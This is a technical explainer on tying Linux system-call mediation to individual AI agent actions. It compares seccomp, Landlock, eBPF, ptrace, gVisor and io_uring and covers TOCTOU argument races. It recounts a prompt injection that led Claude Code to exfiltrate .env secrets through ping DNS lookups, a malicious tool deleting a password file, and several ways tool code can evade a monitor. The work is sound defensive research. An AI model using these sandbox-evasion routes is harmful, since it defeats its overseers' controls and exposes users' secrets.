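# Tying system calls to the individual actions of an AI agent

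## System calls, agent actions and why one policy per process is too coarse

In system-call mediation, a trusted program intercepts the requests, or system calls, that other programs make to the operating system and decides whether to allow each one before the operating system carries it out. An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer by running tools, and mediation offers control over what those tools do, even when the model's command looked harmless. Ordinary sandboxes already restrict system calls, but they usually apply one policy to a process, or to a process and everything it starts. An agent may carry out several actions at once inside a single process, and those actions may need different permissions. A mediator for agents should therefore allow a system call only when the call fits the action that caused it.

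### Processes, threads and system calls

A process is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of every other process. A process can start other processes, and it forms a process tree with all those it starts, directly or indirectly. For example, when a developer types a test command, the shell starts a test runner, which may start a compiler or a small database. All of these processes belong to the shell's tree.

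Threads are parallel lines of execution inside one process. According to the manual page *pthreads(7)* in the Linux man-pages, they share global memory, a process ID, user and group IDs, a current directory and open file descriptors, which are numbered handles for the process's open files and connections. Each thread has its own stack and thread ID. Two threads can do unrelated work, but a file that one of them opens is immediately available to the other.

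Both kinds of code normally reach the disk and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program requests this work through a system call, which *syscalls(2)* in the Linux man-pages describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The program usually calls a library function, which copies the arguments into processor registers and passes control to the kernel. The kernel then performs the operation and returns a result, or refuses and returns an error number. `openat` opens a file, `connect` opens a network connection and `execve` starts a new program in the current process. The arguments are low-level values, such as a file path and some flags or a network address, and do not include the reason for the request.

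### From a tool call to running code

A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to turn its output into activity on a computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer Simon Willison's definition of the whole arrangement: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. In one example, the call uses the `shell` tool to run `cat README.md` and includes an identifier and a working directory. The harness runs the command in a new local process, appends the output to the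 conversation under the same identifier, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

Even `cat README.md` produces a series of system calls. The harness creates a process and loads `cat` into it. Then `cat` opens shared libraries, opens the file, reads it and writes the contents to its output. None of these calls includes the identifier from the model's request. The harness has that identifier, but the kernel receives only the paths, numbers and flags that a thread passes to it.

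Here, an action is one tool call together with everything it causes to run. It can include much more than the command names. *How the agent loop works*, in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK documentation, describes an agent that fixes failing tests by running `npm test`, reading two files, editing one and running the tests again. Each test run is a single tool call, but the action includes the package manager, the test runner and any program the tests start.

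Some tools are functions inside the agent's own program and start no new process. Since version 0.8.0, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has run synchronous Python tool functions on worker threads. These tools share memory and open files with the rest of the agent.

A model can also request several tool calls in one response, which harnesses handle differently. Strands Agents, another toolkit, runs all the calls from one turn in parallel by default. Anthropic's SDK can run read-only tools concurrently, but runs tools that change things, including its shell tool, one after another. Developers can opt their own tools into parallel execution by marking them read-only, but the marking doesn't guarantee that a tool changes nothing. OpenHands' *Parallel Tool Execution* gives a default limit of one call at a time, labels higher limits experimental and warns about tools that share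 state. In its demonstration, one agent delegates to three sub-agents that may each run four tools at once, so twelve tool calls could be in progress together. Running calls in sequence makes overlap rarer but doesn't rule it out, because a command can leave a background process running after its tool call has returned.

### What a reference monitor must do

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that stands between untrusted code and the resources it tries to use, and allows or refuses each request according to a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies this idea to agents by treating the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a process. The protection should then hold whether a bad request comes from an attacker's text, a mistake by the model or a hostile tool.

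Every relevant request has to pass through the monitor, a property known as complete mediation. This is hard to maintain in an agent because its tools reach the same resources by different routes. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers, separate programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared protocol, have to enforce their own limits. The harness can also be a route to these resources. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a design in which the sandbox has no network route, so the harness itself performs any outgoing request that an earlier check has approved. This is deliberate and not a sandbox escape, but a monitor attached only to the sandboxed process would never receive the request.

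The monitor must also resist tampering by the code it checks. Pirch and colleagues examined four extensible assistants that run on users' own machines, and found that all four enforced file access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed input. If a tool runs in a thread of the harness, for example, and the check is a function in that same process, hostile native code in the tool can overwrite the function or the policy it reads. Making the decision in a separate, protected process or in the kernel prevents this. The monitor should also be small, since a bug in it can defeat the whole protection scheme.

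The monitor also has to hold each system call and decide whether to allow it before the kernel executes it. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested a defence that watches events and kills the responsible process when it detects an attack. When a malicious tool deleted a system password file, the defence flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. An attack that needs only one system call is over before this kind of defence can react.

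### What a check on the tool call misses

The most convenient place for a check is in the harness, just before it runs a tool, because the tool call is readable at that point and the harness has the user's request. Prempti, an experimental tool from the team behind the security monitor Falco, checks each tool call there against a set of rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. One rule, for instance, refuses commands that pipe text straight into a shell.

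CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Falco project, acknowledges this limit. If an agent writes a malicious program, compiles it and runs it, the rules receive `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`. Both commands are routine for programmers, and neither shows what the compiled program will do to files or the network.

This can happen even if the agent writes nothing malicious. A poisoned repository can hide the attack in its tests, which the agent runs as part of normal work. One of the attacks in Joos and Pradel's evaluation used a tool named `validate_patch`, which checked the patch as described and then silently deleted the password file. The hidden step doesn't have to be an attack. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. A rule that checks tool calls for commits will not detect it.

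A command's effect can be easy to overlook even when the whole command is visible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time, `ping` was on a list of commands considered harmless, so the agent could run it with any arguments without human approval. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secrets such as API keys from a project's `.env` file and then ping a domain name that contained them. The computer had to look up that name to find its address, and the lookup sent the secrets to the attacker's server.

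Better rules for command text would have caught that case, but they cannot catch every case. A script may fetch more code while it runs or behave differently depending on a file's contents, and no checker can predict the effects of every possible program from its text. Considering how agent systems should be designed, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that enforcement only at the tool call can leave gaps in mediation.

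However a program was started, it needs system calls to open files, make connections and start other programs, so *ClawLess* (2026) enforces its policy at the system call. But a system call doesn't include the reason it was made. A request to open `/repo/config.py` looks the same whether a test is reading the file or an attacker is stealing it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that where a defence is enforced determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. A mediator for agents needs the purpose of each action from the harness, its effects from the kernel, and a reliable link between the two.

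### Two actions in one process

To see what happens without that link, suppose a harness carries out two actions at the same time, in two threads of one process. Action A runs a project's tests. It may read the project in `/repo` and write temporary files to `/tmp/a`, but it does not need network access. Action B fetches a page of documentation. It may connect to `docs.example.org` but does not need the project's files.

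Several Linux mechanisms, including seccomp, Landlock and eBPF, could enforce such limits. But if the sandbox uses any of them to set a single policy for the process, that policy must permit all three operations, or one of the two actions will fail.

| Operation | Intended for | Allowed under one process-wide policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/repo` | A | A and B |
| Write `/tmp/a` | A | A and B |
| Connect to `docs.example.org` | B | A and B |

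The designer meant to grant three action-permission pairs but has granted six. If the code that fetches the page in action B is malicious, or if the page exploits a bug in that code, B can open a file in `/repo` and send its contents over the connection it uses to fetch the page. The policy allows both system calls. Similarly, a poisoned test in action A could use B's network permission to send out files that A is allowed to read.

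The restriction to one host offers limited protection, because an attacker who does not run `docs.example.org` may still be able to collect data there, for example through a public comment form. Joos and Pradel assume in their threat model that attackers can use content they control on otherwise legitimate services.

Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the sets of permissions that n concurrent actions need. The designer intends to grant |P₁| + … + |Pₙ| action-permission pairs, but a shared policy grants n × |P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ|, because every action receives the union of all the sets. In the example, that is 2 × 3 = 6 pairs instead of 2 + 1 = 3. Ten actions with three permissions each, none of them in common, would need 30 pairs and receive 300. The count understates the harm, because the shared policy also combines permissions that are safe separately. An action that can both read the project and open a network connection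 can send the project's contents out.

Granting only the permissions that A and B share would prevent both from running, because they share none. The harness could also change the policy whenever an action starts or ends, but that works only if actions never overlap.

### Why a conventional program has less of this problem

One policy per process is a reasonable design for much conventional software. The threads of a simple web server all do roughly the same job, so a merged policy gives each thread few permissions it does not need. The developer also knows that job in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of Android, where an app usually has a fixed set of tasks, its developer can choose the matching permissions before anyone installs it, and an analyst can check in the code whether the app needs them.

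An agent offers no such starting point, because it has no fixed program to examine. It in effect writes new programs as it works, and the only statement of purpose may be a sentence from the user. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on a certain GitLab issue. Within GitLab, the agent then needs only to reach that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. Rules that a project's owners write in advance are not enough to determine those permissions either. In the instruction files of 64 software projects, Zheng and colleagues found that 73.6% of the rules a computer system could check depended on knowledge of the project or the current task.

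A fixed policy for an agent's process must therefore allow everything its future actions might need, which for a general coding agent comes close to everything its user can do. A policy for a single action can be far narrower, because the harness has both the user's request and the tool call when the action starts. To enforce that narrower policy, a mediator has to intercept system calls where tool code can't bypass or alter the interception. It must keep concurrent actions in separate processes or attribute each system call from a shared process to the action that caused it. It then has to decide whether each call fits its action, quickly enough that the agent can still work. Its builders also have to test it against code that tries to get around it.

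## Choosing where to intercept system calls

Tools on Linux can observe or stop a system call at several points. The choice of point determines how much information a tool has when it decides whether to allow the call, and whether it can still prevent the call's effect. Seccomp, ptrace and some eBPF programs act where the call enters the kernel, when the kernel has only the call's number and the values in the processor registers. Landlock and other eBPF programs act later, once the kernel has worked out which file or connection the call concerns. A user-space kernel such as gVisor handles the call itself, in place of the host's kernel.

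### Seccomp filters

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call a thread makes. According to *seccomp(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the filter receives the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call and up to six arguments. The filter's return value determines whether the kernel carries out the call, fails it with a chosen error number, kills the thread or process, or passes the call to another process. The kernel acts on this value before running the call, so refusing a call prevents its effect.

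The filter receives a system call's arguments as raw values. When a test in action A opens `/repo/config.py`, the filter receives the number for `openat`, a memory address and some flags. The file name is stored at that address, which the filter cannot read. It can refuse every attempt to open a file for writing, because the flags arrive as a plain number, but it cannot distinguish the project's files from the user's SSH keys. The destination of `connect` is also stored in memory, so a filter can deny all internet access by refusing calls that create internet sockets, but it cannot allow only `docs.example.org`. Some newer calls store even their flags in memory. A filter that checks the flags of `openat` must therefore refuse every `openat2` call, or a program can use `openat2` to bypass the check.

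Filtering by number is also error-prone. On x86-64 processors, programs can make calls under a second numbering scheme called x32, which adds a marker bit to each number. A list of forbidden calls that omits the marked numbers is easy to bypass. For this and other reasons, the Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing the permitted calls instead. Such a list is hard to write for a coding agent because nobody knows in advance which compilers, test runners and package managers it will start, and a missing entry may break only a rarely used feature of one of them.

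Filters add little overhead because the kernel runs a short program and doesn't switch to another process. An ordinary user can install one after setting `no_new_privs`, a flag that stops a thread and its descendants from gaining privileges by starting another program. As a result, `sudo` no longer works inside the agent's action.

### One held call under user notification

Seccomp user notification gives a supervisor the information that a filter lacks. The filter selects certain calls, and the kernel holds each of them while the supervisor decides what to do. If action A runs in its own process tree, the procedure in *seccomp_unotify(2)* in the Linux man-pages works as follows:

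1. The harness creates a child process for the tests. The child installs a filter that diverts `openat` and receives a file descriptor on which notifications will arrive. It passes this descriptor to the supervisor and then starts the test runner.
2. A thread in the test runner calls `openat` on `/repo/config.py`. The filter returns the notification verdict, and the kernel puts the thread to sleep without opening the file. Other threads keep running.
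3. The supervisor reads a notification. It contains the call's number and raw arguments, the ID of the calling thread and a unique number, or cookie, for this notification.
4. The supervisor opens the thread's memory through the `/proc` file system, checks with the kernel that the cookie is still valid, and reads the file name. It checks the cookie again before it uses the name. Without these checks it might read the memory of an unrelated program, because the thread could have died and Linux could have reused its ID.
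5. The supervisor compares the name with the files that A may read, and sends its answer with the cookie. The kernel wakes the thread, and `openat` returns.

The supervisor can respond in three useful ways. It can refuse the call, and the kernel then returns an error without performing it. It can tell the kernel to continue. Or it can open the file itself, place the resulting file descriptor in the test runner's process and report success. Linux has let supervisors place file descriptors in another process this way since version 5.9.

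Telling the kernel to continue is risky because the kernel then rereads the file name from memory, and another thread may have changed it. The manual page therefore warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". A mediator that relies on user notification has to prevent this race first.

If a signal interrupts a held call, the kernel may restart the call and notify the supervisor again, so a supervisor that counts operations could count one twice. If the supervisor exits, the result is less dangerous, because later diverted calls fail with an error and the action gains no access.

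A program can also keep calls from reaching the supervisor by installing another filter whose verdict takes precedence. Every verdict that outranks notification blocks the call, so the program gains no new access, but it can hide an attempt from the supervisor's log or make a blocked call appear to succeed. A mediator can prevent this by refusing further filters, although programs that sandbox themselves, such as web browsers, may then fail to start.

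User notification needs no more privilege than an ordinary filter, but every diverted call requires a switch to the supervisor and back. A compiler may open thousands of files, so diverting `openat` slows a build far more than diverting `connect` does. Linux also allows only one listening filter per thread, so a tool that already relies on user notification for its own sandbox can't install a second one.

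### Landlock

Landlock can control access to files without a supervisor. A program builds a set of rules, such as "read anything under `/repo`", and has the kernel enforce them on the calling thread. The kernel applies the rules to the file it has found, so the text of the path doesn't matter. If a poisoned repository contains a symbolic link to the user's SSH key, permission to read `/repo` doesn't extend to the key. A program also can't bypass the rules by rewriting the path in memory, because Landlock never relies on an earlier reading of that path.

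Landlock's network rules are much coarser. They specify ports but not addresses, so a rule that lets action B connect to port 443 lets it connect to that port on any server. Support also depends on the kernel version. Landlock added TCP rules in ABI version 4, which arrived with Linux 6.7. UDP rules came only in ABI version 10, according to *Landlock* in the Linux kernel documentation, dated August 2026. The DNS lookup that leaked secrets in the `ping` attack on Claude Code would normally use UDP, so Landlock's port rules could not have stopped such a lookup on kernels without ABI version 10.

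*landlock(7)* in the Linux man-pages lists further gaps. Landlock doesn't restrict files that were already open when the rules took effect, so before starting an action, a harness should close any files the action shouldn't share. Landlock also can't yet restrict some file operations, including `stat`, which reveals a file's size and dates, and `chmod`, which changes its permissions. It checks read and write access when a program opens a file, not at each later read or write.

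Like seccomp, Landlock needs no administrator rights once a thread has set `no_new_privs`. Its checks run entirely in the kernel and add little time to each call. It cannot pause a call while the harness checks it against the user's request, so the harness must write every rule Landlock will enforce before the action begins.

### Rules that tighten but do not loosen

Seccomp filters and Landlock rules apply to individual threads. New threads and child processes inherit them, and they stay in force when a process executes a different program. A child process can therefore restrict itself just before it runs the tool's command, and the limits then cover every script, compiler and background process in the action.

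A thread can add seccomp or Landlock restrictions, but it can't remove them. If a thread has several seccomp filters, the kernel runs all of them on each call and applies the verdict with the highest precedence. Landlock allows an operation only if every set of rules on the thread allows it. If a worker thread first took on action A's permissions, P₁, and then action B's, P₂, it would be left with P₁ ∩ P₂. In the earlier example that set is empty, so B could do nothing. A harness that reuses worker threads therefore can't use seccomp or Landlock to give each new action fresh permissions.

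The kernel also limits how many restrictions a thread can accumulate. *landlock_restrict_self(2)* in the Linux man-pages gives a maximum of 64 sets of Landlock rules per thread. Seccomp allows 32,768 filter instructions in total and counts four extra instructions for each existing filter. A thread would reach that limit after 512 filters of 60 instructions each.

By default, restricting one thread doesn't affect the other threads already running in its process. Seccomp has an option that extends a new filter to all of them, but the operation fails if another thread has already added its own filter. Landlock gained a similar option in version 8, with Linux 7.0. Before that, multithreaded programs worked around the problem by applying the same rules separately in each thread, as explained by Noack (2025), in *[PATCH v2 1/2] landlock*. As a result, the kernel treated the threads as separate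 sandboxes, which affected rules about sending signals between them.

Landlock's new option is a problem for an agent that runs different actions in different threads, because it overrides any rules another thread already has. Seccomp's option fails in that case. If actions A and B run in sibling threads with separate Landlock rules, code in B could use the option to give A's thread B's network permission in place of A's own limits. This is an exception to the principle that Landlock rules only tighten. The option is a flag that the program passes as a plain number, so a seccomp filter can and should refuse it.

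### eBPF at security hooks and tracepoints

eBPF programs also run inside the kernel, which first checks that they are safe to execute. What they can do depends on where an administrator attaches them. The kernel has security hooks just before sensitive operations, such as opening a file or making a connection, and Landlock uses these same hooks. An eBPF program attached to one can inspect the kernel's own record of the file or the destination address, and can refuse the operation by returning an error.

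Such a program normally runs for every process on the machine. To apply different rules to different actions, it looks up the current thread, process or control group (a set of processes that Linux manages together) in a table that a trusted process maintains and can change at any time. eBPF can therefore replace one action's permissions with another's on the same thread, which seccomp and Landlock can't do. But it can't pause a call while a supervisor queries the harness, so the table must already contain the relevant facts.

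Loading eBPF programs requires administrator-level rights, and the kernel must have eBPF security hooks enabled at boot. A developer's own account often meets neither requirement. The checker that vets eBPF programs is also complex, and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found logic bugs in it.

Tracepoints are places in the kernel meant for observation. An eBPF program at the tracepoint for system-call entry can record the call's number, arguments and thread, and can usually read the file name from memory. The program can't refuse the call, and if it sends the process a kill signal, the thread may finish the call before the signal takes effect. Tracepoints are useful for audit logs and for learning what an action normally does, and their overhead is generally modest.

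Killing a process after a forbidden system call has run is worse than refusing the call, as the deleted password file in Joos and Pradel's test showed. An administrator might restore such a file from a backup, but nobody can recall a secret that has reached an attacker's server. Killing the process also stops any other action that shares it, and killing only the offending thread is likely to leave the process in a permanently inconsistent state, according to *seccomp(2)*. A refusal returns an ordinary error, which the test runner can report and the harness can pass back to the model, so the agent can try something it is allowed to do.

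### ptrace and user-space kernels

A mediator can intercept system calls with `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use to control other programs. The kernel stops a traced thread when it enters a system call and again when it leaves. At each stop, the tracer can read and change the thread's registers and memory. To refuse a call, the tracer replaces its number with −1. Seccomp can reduce the number of stops by sending only selected calls to the tracer.

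With ptrace, a process can usually trace its own children without administrator rights and have the kernel attach it to their descendants automatically. But each stop requires switching to the tracer and back, which slows programs that make many system calls. File names in memory are subject to the same race as under user notification. A thread can have only one tracer, so an agent traced this way couldn't use ordinary debuggers such as `gdb`. For a new mediator on a current kernel, ptrace mainly makes sense when the supervisor has to alter a call or examine its result.

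gVisor replaces much of the kernel that a program would otherwise use. It is itself an ordinary process on the host, but it implements Linux system calls, and keeps its own record of processes, threads and open files. On its usual setup, seccomp interrupts the program's calls and gVisor carries them out. It makes calls to the host kernel when it needs to, and a strict filter limits which ones. It can therefore refuse any call, and has the full arguments when it decides. An attacker who found a bug in Linux's implementation of a call would often be unable to reach it.

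That protection normally covers a whole container, a group of processes with its own view of the machine. To give each action its own policy, a builder could run one container per action or modify gVisor. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that a gVisor sandbox takes about 200 milliseconds to start, compared with about 6 for the paper's own process sandbox, and notes that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new gVisor sandbox for each would add about six seconds of waiting per minute. gVisor also makes individual calls slower, and some build tools depend on details of Linux that it doesn't reproduce.

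### io_uring

Most programs make one system call for each operation, but a program that uses io_uring, a Linux interface for fast input and output, can make fewer. It first calls `io_uring_setup` to create a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel. It then writes requests into the queue, for example to open or delete a file or connect to a server, and can submit many of them with a single call to `io_uring_enter`. In one mode, a kernel thread checks the queue for new requests, so the program can submit them without any further system call.

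A seccomp filter that refuses `openat` or `connect` won't stop a program from submitting the same operations through io_uring. User notification, ptrace and system-call tracepoints also miss these operations, because those mechanisms act when an ordinary call enters the kernel. A supervisor could pause `io_uring_enter`, but the requests are in memory that the program can still change. Landlock and eBPF security hooks still work, because the kernel runs them when it performs the operation. Attribution is harder, though, because a kernel worker may carry out a request for the thread that queued it.

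The simplest way to handle io_uring is to refuse `io_uring_setup`. Many programs that use io_uring fall back to ordinary system calls if it isn't available. The refusal must take effect before the process creates any queue. If a harness already has a queue and then runs a tool in a thread, the tool can write to that queue through shared memory.

### How OpenShell combines the layers

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes how OpenShell, a runtime that sandboxes AI agents, combines several of these mechanisms. Landlock controls file access. By default, it makes system directories such as `/usr` and `/etc` read-only, lets the agent write to `/sandbox` and `/tmp`, and blocks most other paths. A seccomp filter blocks calls that could weaken the sandbox, including `io_uring_setup`, `ptrace`, `bpf` and attempts to install more seccomp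 filters. OpenShell also puts the agent in its own network namespace, a separate set of network connections from which it can reach only a proxy. The proxy checks each destination against the policy.

The order in which OpenShell applies these restrictions matters. It sets up the network first, while it still has the necessary privileges, then switches to an unprivileged user. Switching requires two files in `/etc`, so OpenShell applies Landlock afterwards. It applies the main seccomp filter last because the filter blocks some of the calls that the earlier steps need.

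An operator can change network rules while the agent runs, but has to recreate the sandbox to change file or process restrictions. This fits how the mechanisms work, since a running process can't remove its Landlock rules or seccomp filters, while a proxy can apply a new policy to the next connection.

NVIDIA has also moved the component that makes decisions out of the sandbox. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which a supervisor ran inside each sandbox and launched the agent as a restricted child process. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a later version in which the sandbox contains only the agent and a small unprivileged process called a broker. The broker uses seccomp to trap every socket call and forwards it to a supervisor, which can run in a separate container. The supervisor checks the policy, opens the real connection and relays the data. Even if the agent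 takes over the broker, it can reach the network only through the supervisor, because an outer barrier blocks every other channel. The broker also applies the Landlock rules, so the kernel still decides on file access without consulting the supervisor.

Even this arrangement depends on the kernels and virtual machines that separate the agent from its supervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues run the two in separate hardware-isolated virtual machines, so that the supervisor's network and file policies hold even if the agent takes over its own kernel. In their prototype, the separation reduced socket throughput by 51–70% compared with running both in one virtual machine.

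OpenShell has two limitations for a mediator of individual actions. First, its policy applies to a whole sandbox, so concurrent tool calls in that sandbox share it. The proxy described in the security guide can distinguish between programs by checking which executable opened a connection and which programs started that executable. But if actions A and B both run Python scripts through the same shell, the proxy can't distinguish between them. Second, if the kernel doesn't support Landlock or OpenShell can't open one of the configured paths, the sandbox by default starts without those restrictions and records a warning. Operators who depend on the file rules should select the setting that makes startup fail instead.

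### A rule for choosing

| Mechanism | Information available | Can refuse before the effect? | Privilege | Main cost | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | Call number and raw arguments | Yes | Ordinary user with `no_new_privs` | Very low | A thread and its descendants; optionally all threads |
| User notification | The same, plus thread ID and memory | Yes, if the supervisor avoids the race | As for a filter | A switch to the supervisor and back per held call | As for a filter |
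| Landlock | The actual file; network port | Yes | Ordinary user with `no_new_privs` | Low | A thread and its descendants; all threads optionally since Linux 7.0 |
| eBPF at security hooks | The kernel's record of the file or address | Yes | Administrator | Low; complex to build | The whole machine, narrowed by lookup |
| eBPF at tracepoints | Call number, arguments and some memory | No | Administrator | Low to moderate | The whole machine, narrowed by lookup |
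| ptrace | Registers and memory | Yes, with the same race | Usually the same user | High per stop | A thread, and descendants if requested |
| gVisor | The full call and its own process records | Yes | Can run without administrator rights | Slower startup and calls; some incompatibility | Usually a container |

Wang and Zheng give a sensible rule for their sandbox: use "the earliest enforcement point that can decide a policy soundly". If the harness knows a limit before the action starts, and Landlock or a seccomp filter can express it, that mechanism should enforce it. Only calls that must be allowed or denied based on something that appears at run time need a supervisor. Tracepoints can record both kinds of call, but nothing should depend on them to block calls.

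For action A, which runs tests, the harness can set all the limits in advance. Landlock can allow A to read `/repo` and the system's libraries, and to write to `/tmp/a`. A network namespace with no outside connection is better than a ban on internet sockets, because the tests may start a database and connect to it on the same machine. With these limits in place, no system call from A has to wait for a supervisor.

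Action B needs a supervisor because Landlock can keep it out of `/repo` but can't check destinations to limit it to `docs.example.org`. The supervisor should pause `connect`, as well as `sendto` and other calls that can send data without connecting first, and should open the approved connection itself. Neither action should be able to call `io_uring_setup`. This division assumes that A and B run in separate processes. If they have to share reused worker threads and the builder has administrator rights, eBPF security hooks become more attractive, because a trusted process can change their rules as each action starts and ends.

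## Stopping arguments from changing after the check

Before approving action B's connection to `docs.example.org`, a supervisor has to read the destination from B's memory. If it then lets the call continue, the kernel reads that memory again. Another thread can change the destination between the two reads, making the kernel connect to an address the supervisor never checked. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

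### Two threads and one path

The same thing can happen to a file name. Suppose actions A and B run in two threads of one process, and only the supervisor controls which files they open:

| Time | Thread 1 (action A) | Thread 2 (action B) | Supervisor and kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `openat` on `/repo/config.py` | Runs | The kernel holds the call |
| 2 | Sleeps | Runs | The supervisor reads the path, approves it and replies "continue" |
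| 3 | Sleeps | Writes a different path over the first | The kernel has not yet resumed the call |
| 4 | Wakes with an open file | Runs | The kernel reads the path again and opens the other file |

The supervisor attributed the call to the right action and judged the path correctly, but the kernel still opened a file that neither action may read, perhaps the user's SSH key. Threads share open files, so B can read the key and send it out over its own connection. A merged policy for the whole process would have limited B to what either action may do, but the race removes even that limit.

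Only arguments stored in memory can change after the check. The kernel copies the processor registers as soon as a call begins, so no other thread can change a plain number such as the flags of `openat`. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *seccomp filter*, ordinary filters avoid this race because they can't follow a pointer into memory.

Separate processes can also share memory, either by mapping the same region or because one created the other with an option that keeps their memory shared. Running A and B in separate processes therefore prevents B from rewriting A's arguments only if they share no memory. A's own threads can still race against each other.

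### Why parallel actions make the race ordinary

In a sandbox around a single-threaded program, an attacker who wants to change arguments after the check must first create a second thread or process that shares the program's memory. A harness that runs tools on worker threads already has such threads. Any tool that runs hostile native code can therefore change the arguments of other actions, which may have permissions that the tool lacks.

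Some races happen without an attacker. Threads normally share a current directory, so one tool may change it just as another opens `config.json` by its relative name. If the supervisor works out the full path from the old directory and the kernel uses the new one, the supervisor approves one file and the kernel opens a different one.

Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp*, proposed a kernel change to deal with the race, motivated by the threat of an adversarial agent that starts a second thread to alter an approved argument. When Wang repeated this in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*, the kernel developer Andy Lutomirski objected that the threat had little to do with AI and described it as "multiple tasks, all running untrusted code, potentially sharing an address space". That description also fits a harness with parallel tools.

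### When "continue" is safe

The warning in the Linux man-pages against using user notification for security decisions is mainly about the "continue" reply. User notification is meant to let a more privileged supervisor do things for a process that it can't do itself. A supervisor may let a call continue only if the kernel or another security mechanism would still block it if someone changed its arguments to something unsafe.

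The manual's example is a program that manages containers. When a process in a container asks to mount a disk, which it isn't allowed to do, the manager mounts the disk itself. When the process asks to mount a temporary file system, which it could do without help, the manager lets the call continue. Changing the arguments at that point doesn't help the process, because the kernel still applies the container's normal limits.

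The same reasoning applies to action A. If Landlock already confines action A to `/repo` and its temporary directory, a supervisor can record the path in each `openat` and reply "continue". The log could be wrong because of a race, but the race couldn't let action A open a file outside those directories. Without Landlock or an equivalent restriction, replying "continue" is unsafe.

### What Janus ran into

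This problem is much older than AI agents. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes mistakes made while building Janus, a sandbox in which a kernel module held system calls while a separate program decided whether to allow them. Besides racing to change arguments, a process could replace a symbolic link after the check or move a directory so that `../..` led somewhere else.

File descriptors were a further problem, because protecting an argument from changes doesn't stop a program from changing what the descriptor refers to. In one example, Janus allows a program to offer a service on port 80 over TCP but not over UDP. One thread asks to attach descriptor 7, a TCP socket, to the port. After Janus approves, another thread closes descriptor 7 and reuses the number for a UDP socket. The kernel then attaches the UDP socket, since the argument is still 7.

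Garfinkel described three ways to protect arguments in memory. The version of Janus in the paper copied them into kernel memory before checking them and made the kernel use the copies. This took about a quarter of the kernel module's code, which was less than 2,000 lines. Earlier versions put the copies in a read-only part of the program's own memory, so Janus had to check every call that could make that part writable again. The third way was to disallow shared memory, which was practical at the time because relatively few Linux programs used threads. Disallowing it today would rule out many of the language runtimes and build tools that a coding agent needs.

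Janus didn't support multithreaded programs, and Garfinkel knew of no comparable tool that had solved the problem. Operating systems have since added sandboxing to their kernels, partly to avoid such pitfalls, according to the MIT lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025).

### Leaving paths to Landlock

For file access, the simplest remedy is to leave the decision to Landlock, which checks the file the kernel has found rather than the text of its path. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a program creates a file rule by opening a directory and passing Landlock the resulting descriptor. The rule refers to the directory itself, so changing the current directory during a call doesn't give an action any more access.

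The harness still has to choose the permitted directories before the action starts. Sandlock, the process sandbox from Wang and Zheng, works within this restriction. It lets the harness register a function that receives certain system calls as they happen, but without their file paths. The function can respond by tightening the rules for the rest of the run, for example by denying a directory, but it can't approve a file based on its name, which might change a moment later.

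### Copying the address and making the connection

Landlock can't limit action B to one host, so the supervisor has to check B's connections. It can do this safely if it never lets the original call run. The source code in docs.rs' *sandlock-core 0.7.0* sets out the steps for `connect`:

1. The supervisor copies the destination address from the action's memory into its own.
2. It compares the copy with the list of permitted addresses.
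3. It duplicates the action's socket into its own process, using a call named `pidfd_getfd`.
4. It connects the duplicate to the address in its copy.
5. It returns the result to the action, as if the action's own call had finished.

The original and the duplicate refer to the same socket, so the action's socket is now connected and works normally. If another thread changes the address before step 1, the supervisor checks the changed address and refuses it if it isn't on the list. A change after step 1 has no effect, because nothing reads that memory again. Duplicating the socket can also prevent the descriptor trick that worked against Janus. If the supervisor checks the type of its own duplicate, reusing the descriptor number in the action's process makes no difference.

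Wang and Zheng measured the overhead with a small client and server that exchanged 256-byte messages, both running under Sandlock. The median round trip took 55 microseconds, compared with 20 without the sandbox. The 99th percentile rose from 33 to 114 microseconds. Docker, which leaves established connections to the kernel, had a median of 19 microseconds.

Sandlock adds this delay to every message because its supervisor handles the sending calls as well as `connect`. The delay hardly matters for action B, since fetching a web page usually takes many milliseconds. A test suite that exchanged 10,000 such messages with a local database would take about a third of a second longer. If a policy restricts only TCP ports, not hosts, Sandlock leaves the check to Landlock and adds no delay per call.

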